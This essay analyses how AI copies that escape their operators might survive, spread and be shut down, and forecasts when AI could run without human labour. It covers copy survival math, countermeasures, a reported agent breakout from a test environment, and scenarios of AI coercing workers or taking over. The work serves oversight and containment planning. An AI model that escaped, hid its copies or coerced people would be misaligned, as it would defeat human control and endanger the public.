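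An escaped AI could lose influence each year even if it kept running perfectly, because its influence depends partly on what models everyone else has. Fable 5, for example, was the newest model in its line for only 12 weeks. A copy that escaped on its release day would soon have to compete with better models for work, and the people trying to find it would be running better models too. Even so, old models can remain useful or dangerous for a long time.

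### Who can still stop it

The operator's off switch does not affect copies on other people's machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or someone can stop them too. The paper adds that people can still control a distributed system if they can isolate and monitor its parts, coordinate a shutdown, and plan for everything that might keep running.

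A hosting company can cut off an escaped copy of an AI by closing its account, a payment company can freeze its money, and a government can order either company to act. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends strict identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms, all of which the AI might need. Even imperfect checks would help, because each refusal would take up some of the AI's time and money.

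Removal should be easiest soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has left its operator's control but has no spare infrastructure yet and still depends on machines investigators can identify. If they find it then, a single hosting provider may be able to end the incident.

If the AI has spread by then, its survival depends on two rates. Suppose that each running copy starts new ones at a rate b and loses its machines at a rate d, independently of the others. If d is at least as large as b, the population eventually dies out, however large it was to begin with. If b is larger, a population that starts with n copies dies out with probability

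(d/b)ⁿ.

Suppose hosts shut down each copy after three months on average (d = 4 a year) and each copy makes five new ones a year (b = 5). A population that starts with one copy then has an 80% chance of dying out. The chance falls to 11% with ten copies at the start, and to about one in 800 with 30. This is the best argument that scattered copies would be durable. The first weeks matter so much because there are still few copies then.

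Under the same formula, the population shrinks if authorities shut copies down faster than new ones appear, which is a more achievable goal than finding every copy at once. If they cut the average lifetime of a copy from three months to two, d rises to 6, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 370 in a year. If they cut it to one month, d is 12, and about one copy is left after a year.

These rates are invented, and real copies would not be independent. They would have the same weights and probably similar habits, so whatever exposed one might expose many. A sudden rise in GPU prices or a new rule at a large payment company could affect them all at once. But an intelligent AI might become more careful after losses, which would lower d. The formula also covers only running copies, and somebody could restart the model from a stored file, as with published weights.

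Working out what was happening would also take time. *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. During such an investigation, d would stay low.

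### Data centers and personal computers

How hard it is to shut down an AI depends largely on where its copies run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a shutdown as technically fairly straightforward if the AI runs only in data centers, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers. Data centers are big, use a lot of power and have known owners. There are far more personal computers, and their owners may not know what is running on them.

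But personal computers are poorly suited to running a large model. The 500 gigabytes in the hosting example would fill the memory of 16 high-end gaming GPUs with 32 gigabytes each, so a single personal computer could hold only a much smaller and weaker model. A large model split among households would run very slowly, because home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a server.

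The copies that are hardest to remove are therefore likely to be the least capable. Gruetzemacher describes a similar case, a swarm of modestly or moderately capable agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Removing all of them is difficult because they are so numerous and replace themselves so readily. The trade-off between being capable and being hard to remove would weaken if smaller models became much more capable or ordinary computers gained much more memory, and both have been happening for years.

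### Removing an AI from the whole world

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures the United States could take at short notice against a hostile AI that had spread around the world. It concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

One option for stopping an AI running outside its operator's control is to set off nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 of them. Even then, the pulses might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding reduces a pulse's strength about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. The explosions could also cripple the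 power grids that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to keep the copies from spreading and coordinating, but there is no single switch for it. Traffic passes through more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks, in many countries. Vermeer thinks that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. A partial shutdown could slow the AI down, but copies already running would continue, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

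The third option is to release other AI programs that would find and delete the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. No such programs exist, and Vermeer warns that they might get out of control themselves.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, ranks possible responses by severity. The mildest affect at most one data center. The next level includes closing cloud regions or parts of the network. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and industry, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Before ordering one, a government would have to be nearly certain that the AI was more dangerous than the shutdown.

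Such measures would also only contain the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that if people restored the power and the network before removing the copies, they would face the same problem again. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the copies were gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

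Both analyses consider worst cases. Vermeer assumes an AI that can keep running without human maintainers and is closely tied into important systems. The analysis deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which Vermeer expects to be the better choice when the targets are known. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore weak evidence about a few hundred copies on rented servers, which would still need hosts, payments and people to repair the hardware. Those copies would be hard to eliminate completely but much easier to keep few and weak.

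### What tests and incidents leave unknown

The best score on 11 tests of skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running elsewhere rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several days passed before OpenAI realized they were loose. As far as anyone has disclosed, this was not self-exfiltration. One commenter in *but have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, knew of no reason to think that OpenAI's weights had leaked. If the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, the company could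 have stopped every instance, but only after discovering the escape.

UK AISI tests the skills needed for replication separately and uses simulated payment and cloud services where it can, so its scores don't measure the chance that an escaped AI would survive. A model that fails at a necessary step probably can't replicate by itself. High scores are much weaker evidence that a model can, because a real escape would require it to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. When the institute published the 2025 scores, it considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did worst at the later stages, including keeping their access to computing power, which is the skill that matters most for persistence.

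A short test also provides little evidence about survival over months. Suppose that 100 copies each ran for a day and none lost its machines. By the usual statistical standard, that result would rule out only loss rates above about 3% a day, so a copy's average lifetime could be as short as a month. The risk could also rise after the first day, as bills come due, customers complain or a host begins to investigate.

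More realistic tests would be dangerous. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access took action against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has since tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder to learn how, and how quickly, real hosts, banks and investigators would respond to an escaped AI.

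## Forecasts: when AI could do without people

A copy of an AI on a rented server still depends on the host's technicians, and on the people who run the grid and make the chips. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warned that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. An essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, responds that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because it would lose the people it depends on.

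Without staff, a large power grid would probably stop within hours or days. The essay adds that GPUs last five to seven years and that replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

An AI might work all of this out by itself, but it couldn't be sure of that without practice, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would need practice, since most people have good hands and still have to learn each skill. If the AI practiced first, people would probably notice, because making chips or running its own grid is much easier to detect than lying about its goals. The AI could also force or persuade the people with the right skills to work for it, but it would need all of them,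 which is harder than winning over a few.

The argument applies only to an AI that has long-term goals and wants to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts notes that an AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone, though some humans do commit murder-suicide. An AI could also misjudge its own abilities, so the argument is only partly reassuring.

One reader commented that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks "obvious partial mitigations". An AI could, for instance, stockpile GPUs, shut down nearly all its copies and run the rest on solar panels. A few copies might then last for years, but in that time they would have to build an industry with whatever robots were left. The objection seems right, since the AI would have some chance of surviving, though that chance would depend heavily on which machines already existed when people died.

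### What a self-sufficient AI would need

In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The AIs would need robots to maintain the power plants, the grid and the buildings that house their chips just to stay switched on. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same hardware. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. The robots and every other machine in that chain would need repair. Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against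 dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

This definition requires growth, but an AI could persist without growing. The difference is smaller than it looks, because even a constant population of AIs has to replace worn-out chips, and making a thousand advanced chips takes nearly the same chain of mines, materials and machines as making a million.

An AI would also need robots in place to do the work that people do now. If people were still running the power plants by hand when the last of them died, an AI that knew how to run the plants might not have the robots to do it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

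In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep it going at all without people, "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would run better with no people. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors have greatly raised yields but still need farmers to run them. For the industries that produce and run AI, adequacy roughly means self-sufficiency. People may not notice when an industry reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it.

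### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and, more likely than not, will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of one within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. The two debated their forecasts in 2026 (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

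If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 50 years would put it at about 1.4%, and the chance within 20 years would be 24%, well above Lee's figure. He must therefore expect the yearly chance to be close to zero at first and to rise later. This fits his view that nobody has yet built a robot with all the abilities of a human worker, and that going from such a prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

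Cotra's median date for parity in AI production is mid-2032, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Parity comes after adequacy, so this implies a self-sufficient AI within about six years. The post's author gives late 2034 for a somewhat harder milestone that includes winning wars, and says these estimates changed moderately in the week before publication.

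### Bodies or minds

Factories already produce tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of the robots do useful work. Cotra thinks the main reason is that their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and he doesn't think any current robot comes close.

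Operating a robot by remote control partly tests whether its hardware is good enough, because a person takes the place of the software. In 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a public event, apparently with people steering them. Understanding AI (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough for tending bar but the software was not. That supports Cotra's view, at least for bartending. Changing a worn part inside a chip-making machine would be a much harder test of a robot's hands.

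The same article describes a challenge that the roboticist Benjie Holson set in September 2025, with 15 household tasks such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Within three and a half months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them. But its robot succeeded only 52% of the time, and it took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If each step of a ten-step repair had a 52% chance of success and the robot could not retry any, the repair would work about once in 700 tries.

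Robots are also learning new tasks faster. Physical Intelligence needed 176 examples to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026, another company, Generalist, announced a model that could learn a new task from one demonstration. Koetsier reports in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* that Genesis AI has shown a robot hand cracking eggs and wrapping tape around wires at normal speed, supposedly without human control. These are the companies' own demonstrations, and they don't show how often the robots fail.

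Experts also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* attributes their limits to a lack of physical intuition rather than hardware. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, his argument is that robots lack the touch sensors needed to collect the training data. If he is right, the lack of intuition is hard to separate from the limits of the hardware.

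### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. Lee contrasts it with a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Such a robot would make little sense for a business and would be useless to an AI operating without people.

Suppose that robots have to build their own replacements. If one new robot takes H hours of robot work, including all its parts and materials, and each robot works for L hours before it wears out, the share of all robot work that goes into replacement is

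H / L.

Robots wear out faster than they can replace themselves if H, the hours of robot work needed to build a replacement, exceeds the hours a robot works before it fails. Suppose H is 1,000 hours, an invented figure. A robot that worked nonstop for a week and then failed would provide only 168 hours, about a sixth of the work needed to replace it. One that worked half the time for a year would provide 4,380 hours, so replacement would take up 23% of all robot work. If it lasted ten years, the share would be about 2%.

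Current robots are far from being able to work steadily for ten years. The G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can do physical work for five to 15 minutes before it needs to cool down for about ten minutes, according to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. Some faults appear only after long use. At Agility Robotics, a few robots began to fall over when they crouched because thousands of steps had flexed a circuit board in the leg until a cable came loose.

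The best recent sign of durability comes from a manufacturer. DIGITIMES's *Agibot claims 100% success rate in factory deployment* reports that a humanoid robot loaded more than 3,000 tablets in eight hours without a failure. This suggests that the robot fails at that task less than once in a thousand attempts. The run is much weaker evidence about wear, because by the usual statistical standard, eight hours without a breakdown is compatible with a mean time to failure as short as about 2.7 hours.

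### Unwritten know-how in chip factories

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know details such as which settings on a particular machine prevent a particular problem. An AI without people would be in the same position unless it had already learned what the specialists knew.

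Cotra expects AIs to learn the specialists' work, because automating it would be profitable and companies would train AIs to do it. AIs might also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure automation would be profitable, since replacing a chip factory's staff would save wages but might not increase its output. Cotra answers that the pressure to automate will come from the need to build more factories.

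TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is building 25 chip and packaging plants in 2026, compared with its usual five or six a year, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

There is less evidence that machines are taking over the specialists' work. The trade show SEMICON Taiwan lists systems that carry wafers around a factory, schedule its work and predict faults. It also advertises humanoid robots for chip factories, but that doesn't show that any factory relies on them. TSMC still recruits engineers to maintain its machines and diagnose their faults. The job requires a degree but no experience, so the company evidently expects to train them on the job. This fits Lee's view that the knowledge isn't all in books, but it also suggests that a capable beginner can learn it from colleagues. An AI could do the same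 while it still had human colleagues, much as Google's repair program learned from technicians.

Other industries have begun to deliberately transfer workers' knowledge to machines. *Toyota se lanza a por la fábrica del futuro con 400.000 robots* (Economía Digital, 2026) reports that Toyota wants to teach its machines what its workers have learned over the years.

### The last 1% of the work

A robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and it can do most of a job if someone puts a box of parts next to it. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Each further step towards full automation may also be harder than the last. He says Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in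 11 cities, but people still can't buy a fully self-driving car.

Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do the remaining tasks. Engineers once wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because their developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out that the internet already contained an enormous amount of text, while someone has to collect most of the data on physical work.

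So far, most automation looks like the kind Lee describes. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026). Those installations were nearly 40 times the number of humanoids built. Toyota plans to use up to 400,000 robots from 2028, with 150,000 for its own plants and 250,000 for its suppliers'. The total includes ordinary machines and replacements for existing equipment as well as humanoids (The Village Ukraine's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026)). Olivier (2026) reports in *Toyota veut installer 400.000 robots dans ses usines* that Toyota's workers are training the humanoids and will continue to work beside them.

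### Routes around humanoid robots

Cotra also thinks AIs could become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can assign this a very low probability.

Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. Engineers can build airplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Neither of them has much evidence. Their disagreement is about how fast an AI far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology, and data on robot sales can't settle that.

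### How many people an AI needs

Cotra suggests a weaker milestone that may matter sooner, based on how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might not need robots for the last tasks, because it could coerce that many people or find enough willing helpers. They wouldn't need much training if the AI could watch through cameras and tell them what to do through earpieces.

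Lee doubts that the number could fall so low, because people have to be where the work is. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines need help, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 million people do the work today and machines take over 99% of it. The remaining work would occupy 300,000 people if they could all be in the right place. But if it were spread over 100,000 sites, and each needed someone on hand around the clock, five people per site would make 500,000. Even with 99% of the work automated, an AI would still need far more than a few thousand people. To need so few, it would have to run most sites with nobody there.

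An AI could reduce the number of people it needs by giving up most of its copies, as well as by adding robots. It takes tens of millions of people to sustain millions of copies and a growing industry. A few copies with stockpiled parts might need only a handful of people for some years, until they had to replace their chips.

### Robot production in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counts for 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that gave over 40,000 for China alone in the same period. Counterpoint counted more than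 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), and expects over 50,000 for the year, about three times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

The table shows when the total number of humanoids ever built would pass 10 million and 100 million, starting from 50,000 in 2026. The last row is based on the market research firm IDC's forecast of 510,000 shipments by 2030, in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and assumes the same growth afterwards.

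| Growth in yearly output | 10 million built by | 100 million built by |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every nine months | 2032 | 2034 |
| Doubles every year | 2033 | 2036 |
| Reaches 510,000 in 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

If these rates held, there could be millions of robots within Cotra's ten years. Robots wearing out would hardly change the dates, because when output doubles every year, about half of all robots are less than a year old. But no product keeps doubling forever. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from a small base and because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

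Parts may also slow production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the current supply is enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand a good deal. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they expect factories could be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5–10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Until robots can do that work, building more of them will make an AI more dependent on people in robot manufacturing, even as it needs fewer people in other industries.

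### Which warning signs have appeared

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, "even if they’re not amazing", would count against his forecast. That rise has begun, with output roughly tripling in a year. However, more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing and logistics received 18%, or about 4,000 robots, and by the autumn industrial use was still mostly in pilot projects.

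Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The field has not stagnated, since robots can now learn some tasks from a single demonstration. She also wants to see machines take over more of the work in chip factories and power plants, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether this is happening.

The signs that Lee cares about most, low cost and easy repair, have not clearly appeared. Robots that overheat within minutes are far from replacing a maintenance crew, and tests in data centers have so far covered only narrow, supervised tasks. The evidence from 2026 fits Cotra's forecast somewhat better than Lee's on numbers and learning, but it does little to counter Lee's objection about durability. Both described what they expected over two or three years, so one year of evidence isn't enough to decide between them.

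### Holding power while people do the work

An AI would have to be self-sufficient to survive everyone's death, but it could rule people without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on others in this way. An AI in that position would have a strong reason to keep its workers alive, but it might not have a reason to give them any say.

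Lee also thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse to go along with it. The AI could not survive a general strike at the power plants, but tens of millions of workers would find it hard to organize one, especially if the AI controlled their communications.

People could therefore lose control of AI before it becomes self-sufficient, even if self-sufficiency is a long way off. Some preparations for self-sufficiency would be easier to spot, because factories and power plants are hard to hide. Cotra suggests watching for an AI that takes steps toward supplying itself.

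### What the forecasts can establish

Figures for how often chips fail and how long political leaders stay in office come from thousands of recorded cases. No AI has ever become self-sufficient, so nobody can calculate a rate for it, and the numbers Cotra and Lee give are personal judgments. Both are well informed, and their debate can show which assumptions lead to ten years and which to fifty, but the true answer may lie outside that range.

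Some earlier forecasts expected progress too soon, and others too late. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license, which gave them four and a half years. Understanding AI uses this as a warning about robots. Software, however, has recently progressed faster than expected. According to the Redwood Research post, AIs could handle software tasks around 20 times as long as those in METR's standard tests if the results were easy to check, rather than the expected four times or so. A self-sufficient AI would need both the software and the machines, so neither record shows which forecast to trust.

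Planned Obsolescence points out that small changes in definition can also double or triple the forecast time remaining when the expected date is only a few years away. Published dates may therefore differ partly because people are forecasting different things.

The number of people an AI depends on would be easier to check than any of these dates. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, record which tasks people and machines do at each step, and repeat the exercise over time. If the number of people needed fell from tens of millions toward thousands, that would give warning long before the last worker became unnecessary.
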